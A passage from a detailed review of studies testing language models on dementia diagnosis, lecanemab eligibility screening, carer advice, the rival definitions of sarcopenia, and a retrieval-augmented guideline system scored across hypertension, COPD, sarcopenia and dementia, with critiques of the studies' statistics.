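Gao and colleagues conclude that the models performed about as well as junior doctors and were least stable when drawing up an exercise programme. On average, chief physicians scored significantly higher than three of the models, not including Kimi-K2. A gap of three questions in 25 is also too small to show that chief physicians would usually outscore Kimi-K2.

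### Diagnosis in unfamiliar patients

The most striking figure in Adiniaev and colleagues' review concerns diagnosis. One system used brain scans to predict patients' scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory and thinking. Its fit, measured as R², fell from 0.90 on data from the research project used to develop it to 0.25 on data from another project. R² compares the system's errors with those of someone who guesses the average score for everybody:

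R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a patient's actual score, ŷ is the predicted score and ȳ is the average. An R² of 0.90 means that the typical error is about 68% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. At 0.25, it is only 13% smaller. (R² can also fall because the new patients' scores vary less, so the errors themselves may not have grown as much as the drop suggests.)

A second system classified people as having Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 86% on one outside dataset and to 89% on another. These results show how well a system recognises disease in unfamiliar patients, but they do not measure guideline adherence, because a system can identify Alzheimer's disease without advising on what to do next.

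A newer system performed better. In *AD-CARE*, Hou, Bi and colleagues (2026) built an agent in which a language model chooses specialised tools, such as software that measures brain shrinkage, and weighs their results against diagnostic guidelines. It diagnosed 84.9% of 10,303 cases correctly, and at least 80.4% in each of six groups of patients. Its best result, 98.8%, came from a group with no cases of mild cognitive impairment, the hardest category to separate from the others. Calling everyone in that group healthy would have been right 86% of the time. When neurologists and radiologists used the agent, their accuracy rose by 6% to 11% and they took less than half as long to decide. Although the agent uses guidelines, its score measures correct diagnoses rather than how well it followed them.

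Diagnosis dominates the wider literature too. In *Large Language Models in Dementia Assessment and Management*, Mehta, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) found 35 studies up to June 2025, partly because they included preprints, which Adiniaev and colleagues left out. Of the 35 studies, 28 covered diagnostic support and 26 screening, while only ten were meant for people living with dementia. Mehta and colleagues describe the evidence as largely preclinical, with little testing in real services.

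Safety reporting was also patchy. Ten of the 35 studies reported ethics approval, ten assessed bias and five reported on hallucinations. Some studies of public data may not have needed ethics approval, but any study of a model's medical answers could have counted the facts the model made up.

### Screening clinic records for lecanemab

Miklitz and colleagues tested a task with much clearer rules. They used published expert criteria for lecanemab to sort patients at a memory clinic in Bonn into three groups.

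- Eligible patients had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, a positive amyloid test, an MMSE score of at least 22 and a suitable MRI scan.
- Patients were not eligible if they had any reason for exclusion, such as a previous stroke, epilepsy or blood-thinning drugs.
- Potentially eligible patients had no reason for exclusion but lacked an essential result, such as the amyloid test.

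The clinic's doctors wrote the reports before the drug was in routine use there, so they did not record who qualified for it. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, ran on the hospital's own computers so patient data stayed there. It extracted the relevant facts from each report and quoted the passage that supported each one. An ordinary program then applied the criteria to those facts. The researchers refined the system on 97 reports and tested it on 99 others.

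For comparison, they wrote a second program that searched the reports for fixed words and phrases and applied the same eligibility rules to what it found. Two experienced clinicians separately classified all 99 test reports, then settled their disagreements to produce the reference answers.

| Who classified the reports | Correct out of 99 | Kappa with the reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, then fixed rules | 93 | 0.90 |
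| Word-matching program, then the same rules | 79 | 0.67 |
| First clinician | 91 | 0.87 |
| Second clinician | 93 | 0.90 |

The clinicians' scores are probably slightly too high, because they agreed on the reference answers themselves. The model therefore did at least as well as a specialist could be expected to do with the same reports. It outperformed the word-matching program because it understood language. For example, the program made errors when reports used different wording to say that a scan showed no bleeding, and it sometimes treated a possible diagnosis as confirmed.

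The model found all 16 eligible patients. Five of its six errors excluded someone who was potentially eligible. For instance, it treated psoriasis as a disqualifying immune disease and misclassified beclometasone, a steroid that people with lung disease often inhale. Miklitz and colleagues consider this caution a desirable safety feature, since a doctor can check the quoted passage. But it protects patients only if a doctor also reviews those the model excluded. If the clinic used the system to decide whose records to read, those five people might never get the amyloid test or other result they needed.

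The study shows that a model can read clinic reports reliably enough for fixed rules to work, but not that it could weigh up the treatment itself. The reports did not include ApoE status, and nobody asked the model to discuss the risk of brain swelling with a patient who might prefer to avoid that risk.

### Advice for carers

In one study that Adiniaev and colleagues reviewed, three clinicians marked ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 60 Reddit posts by dementia carers. They judged 93% of the answers factually accurate and none harmful, but the answers scored only 63% for comprehensiveness. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in answers to COPD patients' questions.

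Better prompts may make such advice more practical. *Evaluating Large Language Models to Support Dementia Caregivers* (Oh, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared plain ChatGPT-4o with a version whose prompt drew on research about health and ageing. Ten health professionals and two carers rated answers to questions that carers of people with early-stage dementia often ask. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) published the full study as *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models*.

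The improved prompt raised the scores for relevance, satisfaction and how easily a carer could act on the advice. Accuracy, trust and safety did not change significantly, although with only 12 raters the study could have missed a modest difference. In interviews, the raters complained that both versions were too wordy. They also wanted depth and empathy, and the plain version gave less detail and addressed the carer's situation less. Only two of the raters were carers, so these are mostly professionals' views of what carers need.

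Zhao and colleagues gave models a more conventional test of carers' knowledge, with 149 questions based on an American dementia care programme. GPT-5.2 answered 96.6% correctly. However, most of the questions were true or false, and some of the hardest were badly worded. One statement was "The Alzheimer's patient is unable to perform basic activities of daily living." The answer key lists this as false, because people in the early stages usually can, but 85% of the models answered "true". The sentence could describe one patient or all of them, so the ambiguous wording partly explains the models' mistake.

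Another question was about what to do when a person with dementia breaks eye contact during a conversation. The correct response in the answer key is to pause and try again a few minutes later, but 79% of the models advised moving back into the person's line of sight. Zhao and colleagues argue that this advice favours continuing the conversation over letting the person rest. That is a fair warning about a likely tendency in the models, but a carer in the room could see whether the person was tired or had just looked at the television.

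### The missing test on antipsychotics

No published study appears to have tested whether models follow the advice on antipsychotics in dementia. The closest work covers other patients or drugs. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (Socrates, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models could spot drugs that older people in general might stop taking. *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care*, a 2025 review, reports that ChatGPT did about as well as professionals at advising on stopping benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives. Its advice got worse in complex cases, and some of it was potentially harmful.

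Doctors often depart from dementia guidelines themselves. In the United States, the Choosing Wisely campaign advised against antipsychotics as the first treatment for agitation in dementia. *Trends in antipsychotic prescribing among community-dwelling older adults with dementia, 2010-2018* found that the share of patients prescribed an antipsychotic still rose from 9.4% in 2010–2012, before the advice came out, to 16.0% in 2016–2018. Some of those prescriptions will have been justified, but a model that learned from common practice could easily suggest the drugs too soon.

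A test could follow the man who hits out at his wife through three stages. The tester would first describe only the hitting and record whether the model asks about pain before it mentions a drug. Next, the tester would add that he has injured her and that other measures have failed, which makes an antipsychotic a reasonable option. Finally, the tester would say that six weeks have passed and he is calm and still taking the drug. The model should then advise a review of whether he still needs it.

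## How well do models answer questions on sarcopenia, which has several rival definitions?

Specialists have rated chatbots' answers to common patient questions about sarcopenia highly. In the main study, 87% to 90% of the ratings were "good" or better. But deciding who has sarcopenia is the hard part, because European and Asian experts define it differently, and a person can have it by one definition but not the other. The studies described here did not test whether models apply either definition correctly.

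### One man, two diagnoses

The European Working Group on Sarcopenia in Older People published its second set of criteria, known as EWGSOP2, in *Sarcopenia: revised European consensus on definition and diagnosis* (Cruz-Jentoft, Bahat and colleagues, 2018). The Asian Working Group for Sarcopenia (AWGS) set out its 2019 criteria in *Asian Working Group for Sarcopenia* (Chen, Woo and colleagues, 2020).

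Both groups use similar measurements. The doctor tests the patient's grip with a handheld device and measures how long they take to stand up from a chair five times without using their arms. An X-ray scan (DXA) or a weak electric current (bioimpedance) is then used to estimate the muscle mass in the arms and legs. The muscle index is this mass in kilograms divided by the square of the patient's height in metres.

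| | EWGSOP2 | AWGS 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Low grip strength | Below 27 kg (men) or 16 kg (women) | Below 28 kg (men) or 18 kg (women) |
| Slow chair stand, five rises | More than 15 seconds, counts as low strength | 12 seconds or more, counts as low performance |
| Low muscle index (kg/m²) | Below 7.0 (men) or 5.5 (women) | Below 7.0 (men), or for women 5.4 by DXA and 5.7 by bioimpedance |
| Slow walking | 0.8 metres a second or less, a sign of severe disease | Below 1.0 metre a second, counts as low performance |
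| Sarcopenia | Low strength and low muscle mass or quality | Low muscle mass with low strength, low performance or both |

A 70-year-old man with a grip strength of 27.5 kg, a muscle index of 6.8 and a chair-stand time of 11 seconds has sarcopenia under the Asian criteria (AWGS 2019) but not under the European criteria (EWGSOP2). His muscle index is low by both, but his grip is below the Asian limit of 28 kg and above the European limit of 27 kg. His chair stand is also fast enough for his strength to be normal under EWGSOP2, so he does not even have "probable sarcopenia", the European label for low strength alone.

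This man would have had sarcopenia under the European group's original 2010 definition as researchers commonly applied it, with limits for men of 30 kg for grip strength and 7.26 for muscle index.

Woo (2025), in *Sarcopenia – the need for an Asian perspective*, suggests that ethnicity and social influences on body composition may both contribute to the regional difference. The limits are also approximate. Cruz-Jentoft and colleagues usually set theirs two standard deviations below the average for healthy young adults, rounded them for convenience and acknowledged that some were arbitrary.

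### The 2025 revision and the search for a global definition

The Asian group changed its criteria again in November 2025, in *A focus shift from sarcopenia to muscle health*. Diagnosis now requires both low muscle mass and low strength. Physical performance no longer counts, and the criteria extend to people aged 50 to 64, with separate cut-offs. *新しいサルコペニアの診断基準（AWGS 2025）のお知らせ*, a Japanese notice about the change, tells readers to stop using the 2019 version. The European group appears not to have revised its criteria since EWGSOP2.

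The man above still has sarcopenia under the 2025 criteria, but small changes to his results produce other combinations of diagnoses. All three men in this table are 70 and have a muscle index of 6.8.

| Grip strength and chair-stand time | EWGSOP2 | AWGS 2019 | AWGS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5 kg, 11 seconds | No | Yes | Yes |
| 31 kg, 13 seconds | No | Yes | No |
| 31 kg, 16 seconds | Yes | Yes | No |

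Adulkasem, Vanitcharoenkul and colleagues (2026), in *Transition between 2019 and 2025 sarcopenia definitions*, applied the 2019 and 2025 Asian definitions to 2,456 Thai adults aged 60 or over. The share with sarcopenia was 18.1% under the 2019 criteria and 28.3% under the 2025 criteria. Of the 696 people who met the 2025 criteria, 367 did not meet the 2019 ones, and another 116 people met only the 2019 criteria. The two definitions agreed on 80.3% of people, which gives a kappa of only about 0.46.

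Many of the new cases were heavier people. The 2025 criteria let doctors divide muscle mass by body mass index (BMI) instead of height squared, because the height-based index almost never identifies low muscle mass in anyone with a BMI of 24 or more. The newly diagnosed people had a higher risk of falls than people who had sarcopenia under both versions. Adulkasem and colleagues caution that only long-term follow-up can show whether the wider definition identifies people who need help or leads to overdiagnosis.

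The Global Leadership Initiative in Sarcopenia (GLIS), an international project, aims to replace the rival criteria with a single classification (Beaudart, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025, *Health outcomes of sarcopenia*). Its members have agreed on what sarcopenia consists of, but not yet on how to measure it. In *Operationalizing the Global Leadership Initiative in Sarcopenia*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of turning the concept into a diagnosis in the same 12,116 Chinese adults, and found that between 3.3% and 31.9% had sarcopenia, depending on the method.

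The same paper shows that even specialists can misapply the criteria. It compares the six methods with AWGS 2019 and correctly explains that AWGS 2019 requires low muscle mass. Yet 436 of the 1,055 people it counts as having sarcopenia by that definition had a normal muscle index. The totals fit a different rule, which requires low grip strength plus either low muscle mass or a slow chair stand. This mistake does not affect the range from 3.3% to 31.9%. A model could make the same mistake even if it quoted every cut-off correctly.

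### A misprint that is still in circulation

Some published tables give the European muscle index limit for women as 5.5 and others as 6.0, because the table of cut-offs in the original EWGSOP2 paper mistakenly gave 6.0. In May 2019 the European group published a correction to 5.5 and changed the online version.

Years after the correction, *Mitochondrial dysfunction in age-related sarcopenia*, a review from October 2025, still gives the wrong figure of 6.0. It also describes the Asian group's six-metre walk as a six-minute walk. Buccheri and colleagues give the correct 5.5 in their review of August 2026, while *Rehabilitation Strategies for Patients with Femoral Neck Fractures in Sarcopenia* gives 5.0. Sources already disagree on the newest Asian criteria too. For men aged 50 to 64 measured by bioimpedance, the Japanese notice gives a limit of 7.5 and Adulkasem and colleagues give 7.6.

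The misprint would change the diagnosis for a woman with a grip strength of 15 kg and a muscle index of 5.8. She has confirmed sarcopenia if the limit is 6.0, but only probable sarcopenia if it is 5.5. Both figures probably appear many times in the medical papers used to train a model. A tester who copied the answer key from a review containing the misprint would mark a correct answer as an error. Checking the key against the corrected original would prevent this.

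### Twenty questions from patients

Huang, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the performance of large language models in sarcopenia-related patient queries*, tested ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 in April 2025. They took 25 questions from clinical experience and patient information, including the websites of a US ageing institute and a British research centre, rather than from a guideline. They then kept the 20 that patients ask most often. Ten of these concerned the causes of and risk factors for sarcopenia, and only two concerned diagnosis.

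Three clinicians who research sarcopenia or ageing rated every answer without knowing which chatbot had written it. A "good" answer could contain minor errors that were unlikely to mislead a patient. A "moderate" one had errors or ambiguities that could lead to worse care unless someone cleared them up. Each chatbot answered 20 questions, so it received 60 ratings.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 | ChatGPT-4.5 |
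|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 29 | 24 | 25 |
| Good | 23 | 29 | 29 |
| Moderate | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good or better | 87% | 88% | 90% |
| Average answer length | 584 words | 417 words | 360 words |

The chatbots did not differ significantly overall. DeepSeek scored higher than ChatGPT on risk factors (p = 0.0098), but this was one of six topics and included five questions. Little evidence supports the paper's suggestion that Gemini could help with uncertain diagnoses. Gemini and ChatGPT received identical ratings on the two diagnosis questions, and ChatGPT did slightly better on the causes of the disease, although the paper calls this a strength of Gemini too.

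The answers also scored well for comprehensiveness, at about 4 out of 5 for all three chatbots. Raters were much less satisfied with the comprehensiveness of chatbot advice on COPD and dementia. Newer models and longer answers may explain part of the difference, although DeepSeek used 220 more words than ChatGPT and scored almost the same (4.02 against 3.95).

The paper reports that no rater marked any answer "poor", but it excludes one ChatGPT answer from the comprehensiveness scores for being "poor". The contradiction is most likely a wording error, which would not affect the main result. Only answers that most raters considered good were supposed to be scored for comprehensiveness, and ChatGPT received five "moderate" ratings on risk factors, enough for one answer to fall short.

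A more serious problem is that the raters may not have used the same definition. Two work in Australia, where Huang and colleagues say doctors often use the European criteria, and one works in South Korea, where the Asian criteria apply. The researchers acknowledge that this could have led raters to grade the same answer differently, but they report no measure of agreement that would show whether it did. The effect was probably small for general questions about causes or exercise, but could have been large for questions that depended on a cut-off.

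### Thirty-four raters on diet

In *Assessing ChatGPT's Role in Sarcopenia and Nutrition*, Karataş, Demirci and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o 20 questions in November 2024, taken from their own patients and a Google search. Thirty-four experts rated the answers from 1 to 5, using their clinical experience and guidance from the European working group and the American Society for Nutrition. The answers averaged 4.7 for relevance and 4.6 for accuracy, clarity and completeness.

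Agreement between the raters was poor, with an intraclass correlation of 0.416 overall and 0.127 for accuracy. These figures seem to describe the average of all 34 raters' scores. If so, the formula used earlier for the hypertension reviewers gives about 0.02 for a single rater's overall scores, which is close to zero. Karataş and colleagues rightly point out that nearly all the scores were 4 or 5, which lowers this measure much as a high pass rate lowers kappa. The study shows that experts liked the answers, but it can't reliably show which answers were better than others.

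The three questions with slightly lower ratings were practical ones about how much protein to eat and from which foods, whether and how to take protein supplements, and whether cutting carbohydrates raises the risk of sarcopenia. The researchers dropped the original rating scale's criterion on whether the content was evidence-based, because ChatGPT did not cite sources for each answer and might invent them. ChatGPT could have scored badly on that criterion.

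### Exercise messages for 13 other conditions

Exercise is the main treatment for sarcopenia, so advice about exercise is especially important. In *Quality of AI-generated exercise awareness messages for older adults*, Bayala, Ouedraogo and colleagues (2026) used a 2021 consensus from the International Conference on Frailty and Sarcopenia Research as their answer key. They tested 13 conditions, including COPD and dementia but not sarcopenia.

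In July 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 for a message of up to 150 words on each condition. The prompt did not mention the consensus. A geriatrician and a sports physician rated how closely each message matched the consensus. Accuracy averaged 4.58 out of 5 for Claude, 4.08 for ChatGPT and 3.31 for DeepSeek. Neither rater found any invented information.

Some of the other scores look less informative. Both raters gave all 13 of Claude's messages a 4 for clarity and all 13 of ChatGPT's a 5, as if they were rating each chatbot's general style. The intraclass correlation between the raters was 0.668, but its confidence interval ran from −0.074 to 0.790, so the true agreement could be close to zero.

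The messages were also hard to read. Bayala and colleagues estimated the US school grade needed to understand them with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A message averaging 15 words per sentence and 1.75 syllables per word scores at grade 10.9, about the median for all three chatbots. The recommended level for patients is grade 6 to 8. Ten-word sentences with 1.6 syllables per word would lower the score to about grade 7. A user could ask for this in the prompt, but the formula only counts words and syllables. Nobody in the study asked older people whether they understood the advice or would follow it.

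### Cut-offs and definitions remain untested

Kabak and colleagues' four-condition study also includes sarcopenia, but none of the three studies above gave a model a patient's measurements and checked the diagnosis. None recorded whether the answers identified the definition used. High marks for explaining sarcopenia therefore do not show whether a model can diagnose it correctly or will specify which definition it is using.

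A tester could start by asking about the three 70-year-old men in the earlier table. Because each has a different pattern of diagnoses, a model's answers to all three would show which definition it was applying, even if it did not name one. Repeating the questions with a definition specified would then distinguish a model that defaults to another region's criteria from one that cannot apply the specified ones. When the question specifies no definition, a complete answer about the man with a 27.5 kg grip would say that he has sarcopenia by the Asian criteria but not by the current European ones. A rater in Seoul might accept a simple "yes" that a rater in Melbourne might mark wrong.

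## Do scores differ between the four conditions when one system is tested on all of them?

Kabak and colleagues tested one system on all four conditions. Physicians gave its answers average scores of 4.36 to 4.45 out of 5 on hypertension, COPD and sarcopenia, but 3.67 on dementia. The dementia average probably comes from only six questions, so it is weak evidence that the system is worse at dementia.

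The separate studies of each condition cannot show whether one system scores differently across the four, because they used different questions, models and markers. A fair comparison has to use the same system, markers and scale for every condition, as this study did.

### A guideline for patients with several diseases

The system, FHIR-RAG-MEDS, is named after FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. It gives a patient's record and guideline text to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that can run on a hospital's own computers, so that patient data stays there.

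The guideline text came from CAREPATH, a European research project on older people who have several diseases along with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Its doctors had merged advice from several guidelines into one document. According to *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services*, the topics range from heart failure and diabetes to frailty and support for carers. Software engineers then drew flowcharts from the text and wrote rules that a computer could follow. Kabak and colleagues say such projects often take three to six months to analyse the guidelines and another three to six months to build and test the software. They wanted to know whether retrieval could deliver similar advice sooner.

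The physicians based their answer key on the CAREPATH document, not directly on the GOLD report or the ESC guideline, so the scores do not measure adherence to either. The dementia part of the document covers only mild cognitive impairment and mild dementia, so the results are probably weak evidence about advice for later stages.

The scores by condition come from a February 2026 preprint, which used about 70 questions. The journal version, published later that year, used 139. Kabak and colleagues again report that their system outperformed medical language models, but the abstract doesn't include scores by condition, which may differ on the larger test.

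### From a guideline to an answer

Kabak and colleagues use the example of an 85-year-old woman with hypertension, cognitive impairment and a history of falls that injured her. If a doctor asks how to approach her drug treatment, their system answers in six steps, the first two of which it completes before anyone asks a question.

1. Software cuts the guideline into chunks of 1,200 units. Each chunk repeats the last 100 units of the one before, which helps when a cut falls in the middle of a sentence. The units are probably characters, the default in the software the team used, so a chunk is about 200 words long.
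2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database stores the lists.
3. When the doctor opens the woman's record, the system fetches her diagnoses, drugs and measurements. Llama condenses them into a short summary.
4. The system joins the summary to the doctor's question, and the embedding model turns the combined text into another list of numbers.
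5. The database finds the four chunks whose lists are closest to that one.
6. Llama receives the question, the summary and the four chunks, and writes the answer.

The database measures closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for a chunk. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their vector lengths. If the lists had only three numbers, the question about the woman might be (2, 1, 0) and a passage on blood pressure in frail patients (4, 2, 1). Their similarity would be 10 / (2.24 × 4.58), or about 0.98. A passage on pregnancy with the list (0, 1, 3) would score only 0.14, so the system would leave it out.

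A passage can be close in meaning to a question without answering it. A recommendation to start treatment and an exception for frail patients are about the same subject, but the search may return only one of them. Four chunks also hold only about 800 words, if their size is measured in characters. The advice this woman needs could be spread over the parts on hypertension, dementia, frailty and commonly used drugs, so answering a question about a patient with several diseases may require more text than the system fetches.

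Tables are also a serious problem for a system that searches clinical guidelines, because guidelines put many of their thresholds in tables. Kabak and colleagues warn that cutting a document into chunks can break a table apart, and that tables are harder to match by meaning. If a cut separated the rows of a COPD treatment table from their headings, Llama might receive the name of an inhaler without the group of patients it is for.

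Errors can also arise when Llama summarises the patient's record. If the summary leaves out the woman's falls, neither the search nor the answer can take them into account. The team chose Llama partly because it summarised a set of example records well, but they report no separate score for this step. The one test question they print asks about the first drug for a patient with diabetes and hypertension. A system could answer it without opening a record, because the question names the patient's diseases, so the scores may be a poor measure of how well the system reads records.

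### Scores by condition

Three geriatricians separately marked every answer from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (completely correct). The judge model, Prometheus 2, used the same scale. The software measures below Prometheus 2 in the table run from 0 to 1.

| | Hypertension | COPD | Sarcopenia | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' average | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.36 | 3.67 |
| Judge model's average | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.36 | 4.00 |
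| Answer correctness | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.780 |
| Answer similarity | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.939 | 0.942 |
| Faithfulness | 0.789 | 0.767 | 0.785 | 0.859 |
| Context precision | 0.958 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.903 |
| Context recall | 0.905 | 0.897 | 0.935 | 0.776 |
| BERTScore | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.737 | 0.637 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.299 | 0.259 | 0.465 | 0.254 |
| METEOR | 0.463 | 0.364 | 0.640 | 0.378 |

The physicians also marked 12% of the answers as lacking specific advice that a doctor could act on, even where the content was accurate. They wanted more practical recommendations, particularly on sarcopenia.

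### Different measures, different orders

The condition with the best score depends on the measure. Ranking the four by answer correctness gives the same order as the physicians' ranking. Ranking them by answer similarity, which compares the overall meaning of an answer with that of the reference answer, gives the reverse order, with dementia first and hypertension last. The differences in similarity are tiny, but they show that this measure is a poor guide to what doctors value.

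Sarcopenia scores much higher than the other conditions on measures of word overlap. Its ROUGE-L score is more than 50% higher than that of hypertension, although the physicians gave the two almost equal marks. Perhaps the sarcopenia answers and the reference answers both reused the guideline's wording.

Dementia scores lowest on answer correctness and highest on faithfulness. This is possible because an answer can be faithful to the wrong passage. If a doctor asks when to stop a dementia drug and the search returns a passage on starting it, a model can repeat that passage accurately without answering the question.

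Kabak and colleagues conclude that their system was most robust "particularly in the sarcopenia and dementia domains", but the physicians' marks contradict this for dementia.

Some of the measures were also unstable. In an earlier version of the paper, Kabak and colleagues reported the same averages from the physicians and, for their own system, from the judge model, but very different faithfulness figures.

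| | Hypertension | COPD | Sarcopenia | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, earlier version | 0.599 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.481 |
| Faithfulness, February 2026 | 0.789 | 0.767 | 0.785 | 0.859 |
| Context recall, earlier version | 0.903 | 0.792 | 1.000 | 0.811 |
| Context recall, February 2026 | 0.905 | 0.897 | 0.935 | 0.776 |

Dementia went from the lowest faithfulness score to the highest, and sarcopenia lost its perfect score. Much of the ranking reversed within months. Answer correctness was steadier, changing by less than 0.03 in every condition, and dementia scored lowest on it both times.

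### Perhaps six questions on dementia

The preprint does not give the number of questions for each condition, but it can be inferred fairly well from the judge model's average scores. Prometheus 2 gives whole-number marks, so each average must be a whole number divided by the number of questions. The sarcopenia averages are all consistent with 11 questions (4.3636 is 48/11), and the COPD averages with 13 (4.3846 is 57/13). For hypertension, the system's average is consistent with 38 questions, but the averages of the models it was compared with are consistent with 37, possibly because one answer is missing.

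The dementia averages are consistent with multiples of one sixth, which suggests six questions. With 12 questions, about half of the averages would fall between those multiples, but none of the nine separate dementia averages in the two versions of the paper does. The most likely question counts for the four conditions are therefore 38, 13, 11 and 6, which add up to 68 and fit the description of approximately 70 questions. Readers can check these counts in the team's supplementary files, which contain every question.

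With so few questions, two bad answers could explain the whole dementia result. Four answers with an average mark of 4.5 and two with a mark of 2 give 22/6, or 3.67. A rough calculation shows how easily chance could produce the gap between dementia and hypertension. The standard error of a difference between two averages is

SE = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where s is the typical spread of marks from one question to another, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. If s is one point, 38 and 6 questions give a standard error of 0.44. The physicians' gap of 0.78 is about 1.8 times that, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in 12 even if the system were equally good at both. Dementia also attracts attention only because it came last of four, which makes a chance result more likely still. A smaller spread would make the gap more convincing, but on the judge model's marks it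 is only 0.45, or about one standard error.

Nothing separates the other three conditions. The largest gap between them is 0.09 points, far smaller than the standard error for any pair.

The preprint gives a margin for each of the physicians' averages (±0.10 for hypertension and ±0.15 for dementia) but does not define it. The margins cannot be the spread of the individual marks, because whole-number marks that average 4.45 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.50. If they are the spread between the three physicians' averages, they show that the physicians agreed overall but do not account for how few questions were marked.

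A tester would need about 63 questions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true half-point gap between two conditions, again assuming a spread of one point. The 139 questions in the journal version would give about 35 per condition if divided evenly, enough to detect a gap of roughly two-thirds of a point.

### Who marked the answers

The physicians' average score equals the judge model's to two decimal places in every condition except dementia. Kabak and colleagues report a strong correlation between the automated scores and the physicians' (r = 0.85) but do not mention the matching averages. Their supplementary files include the physicians' responses and the judge model's results, so readers can compare the two sets of marks answer by answer.

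The three physicians agreed closely with one another, with a kappa of 0.79. The ten physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study had a lower kappa, even though the answers were much shorter.

The physicians, who are also co-authors, marked only the answers from FHIR-RAG-MEDS, so they must have known which system wrote them, and they had no other model's answers for comparison. A generous marker would probably be generous on all four conditions, so these limitations matter less for ranking the conditions than for the claim that the system outperforms other models, which depends entirely on the automated measures.

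### Three explanations for the dementia score

Chance could account for the low dementia score, as the calculation above shows, but there are two other plausible explanations.

The CAREPATH advice on dementia may be harder to turn into definite answers, as is much of NICE's. Kabak and colleagues attribute some of the variation in the dementia marks to complex scenarios and occasional gaps in the system's understanding of the context. If the nature of the advice made the questions hard, other models should also have scored poorly on them. In the February 2026 version, the judge also gave all four models without retrieval their lowest averages on dementia, although for two of them the next lowest average was less than 0.1 higher. In the earlier version, only one of the four had its lowest average on dementia.

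The search may also have worked less well for dementia, which had the lowest context recall of the four conditions, at 0.776. The fetched passages left nearly a quarter of the content of the reference answers unsupported. But in the earlier version, COPD had the lowest context recall, at 0.792, and the physicians still gave its answers 4.38. Context recall would also fall, even if the search worked perfectly, if a physician included something from experience that was not in the guideline.

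The small number of questions is enough to explain the result, and the evidence for the other two explanations is too unstable to add much. To help tell the explanations apart, a physician could pick out the right passages by hand and give them to Llama with each dementia question. If the scores rose to the level of the other conditions, the search was the problem. If they stayed low, the problem would be the questions, the guidance or the model's ability to use it.

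### How much retrieval added

Kabak and colleagues compared their system with four small open models. Three of them, Meditron, BioMistral and OpenBioLLM, are designed for medicine. The fourth was Llama 3.1 8B, the model their system uses, without the guideline. This is the clearest comparison because the same model wrote both sets of answers. The study did not include a leading commercial chatbot in the comparison, so it cannot show whether a small model with the guideline does better than a large one without it.

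The judge model's averages for Llama changed between the two versions of the paper, and so did the apparent benefit of retrieval.

| | Hypertension | COPD | Sarcopenia | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with retrieval | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.36 | 4.00 |
| Llama alone, February 2026 | 3.35 | 4.08 | 3.91 | 3.17 |
| Gain, February 2026 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Gain in the earlier version | 1.00 | 0.15 | −0.09 | 0.33 |

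Only the gain on hypertension is convincing. It was at least one point in both versions, over 37 or 38 questions, and the missing answer could not change it much. In the other three conditions, the February gain was only four or five marks each. On dementia, for example, Llama earned 24 marks out of 30 with retrieval and 19 without, so raising a single answer from 1 to 5 would nearly close the gap. In the earlier version, plain Llama scored slightly higher on sarcopenia than Llama with the guideline.

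Even the gain on hypertension reflects both better medical advice and closer agreement with one particular guideline. The physicians based their reference answers on the guideline that the system could search. Plain Llama was not given that guideline and may have given advice from another respectable one, for which the judge would have marked it down. Closer agreement is useful to a hospital that wants its own guideline followed, but it does not by itself mean better advice on hypertension.

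### Weaker models gain more

Other tests suggest that retrieval helps weaker models most. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* tested the same models with and without the text of a German guideline for oral and maxillofacial surgery, using questions about that guideline. An automated judge marked the answers. Retrieval raised accuracy by 0.64 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80). Most of the gain came from the weaker models, and the gain for the strong ones was small or not statistically significant.

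Providing the guideline had a much larger effect on invented content, which appeared in 42% of answers without the guideline and 4% with it. In a follow-up with 20 questions on a second guideline, about a jaw disease that certain bone drugs can cause, the figure fell from 40% to 4%, and accuracy rose by 1.07 points. Both guidelines come from neighbouring fields of surgery, so the size of the effect may be different for dementia or COPD.

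The study also shows why the base model has to stay the same. In the researchers' first comparison, a model with the guideline scored 34% higher than other models without it, but this result mixed the effect of the guideline with differences between the models.

*RAG-Enhanced Open SLMs for Hypertension Management Chatbots* (Aguzzi, Magnini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with eight small open models that could run on a patient's own device. Retrieval significantly improved the results of some models, such as Gemma 3. Newer models, such as Qwen3, already did well when the prompt contained all the documents, and the further gain from retrieval was small and often not significant.

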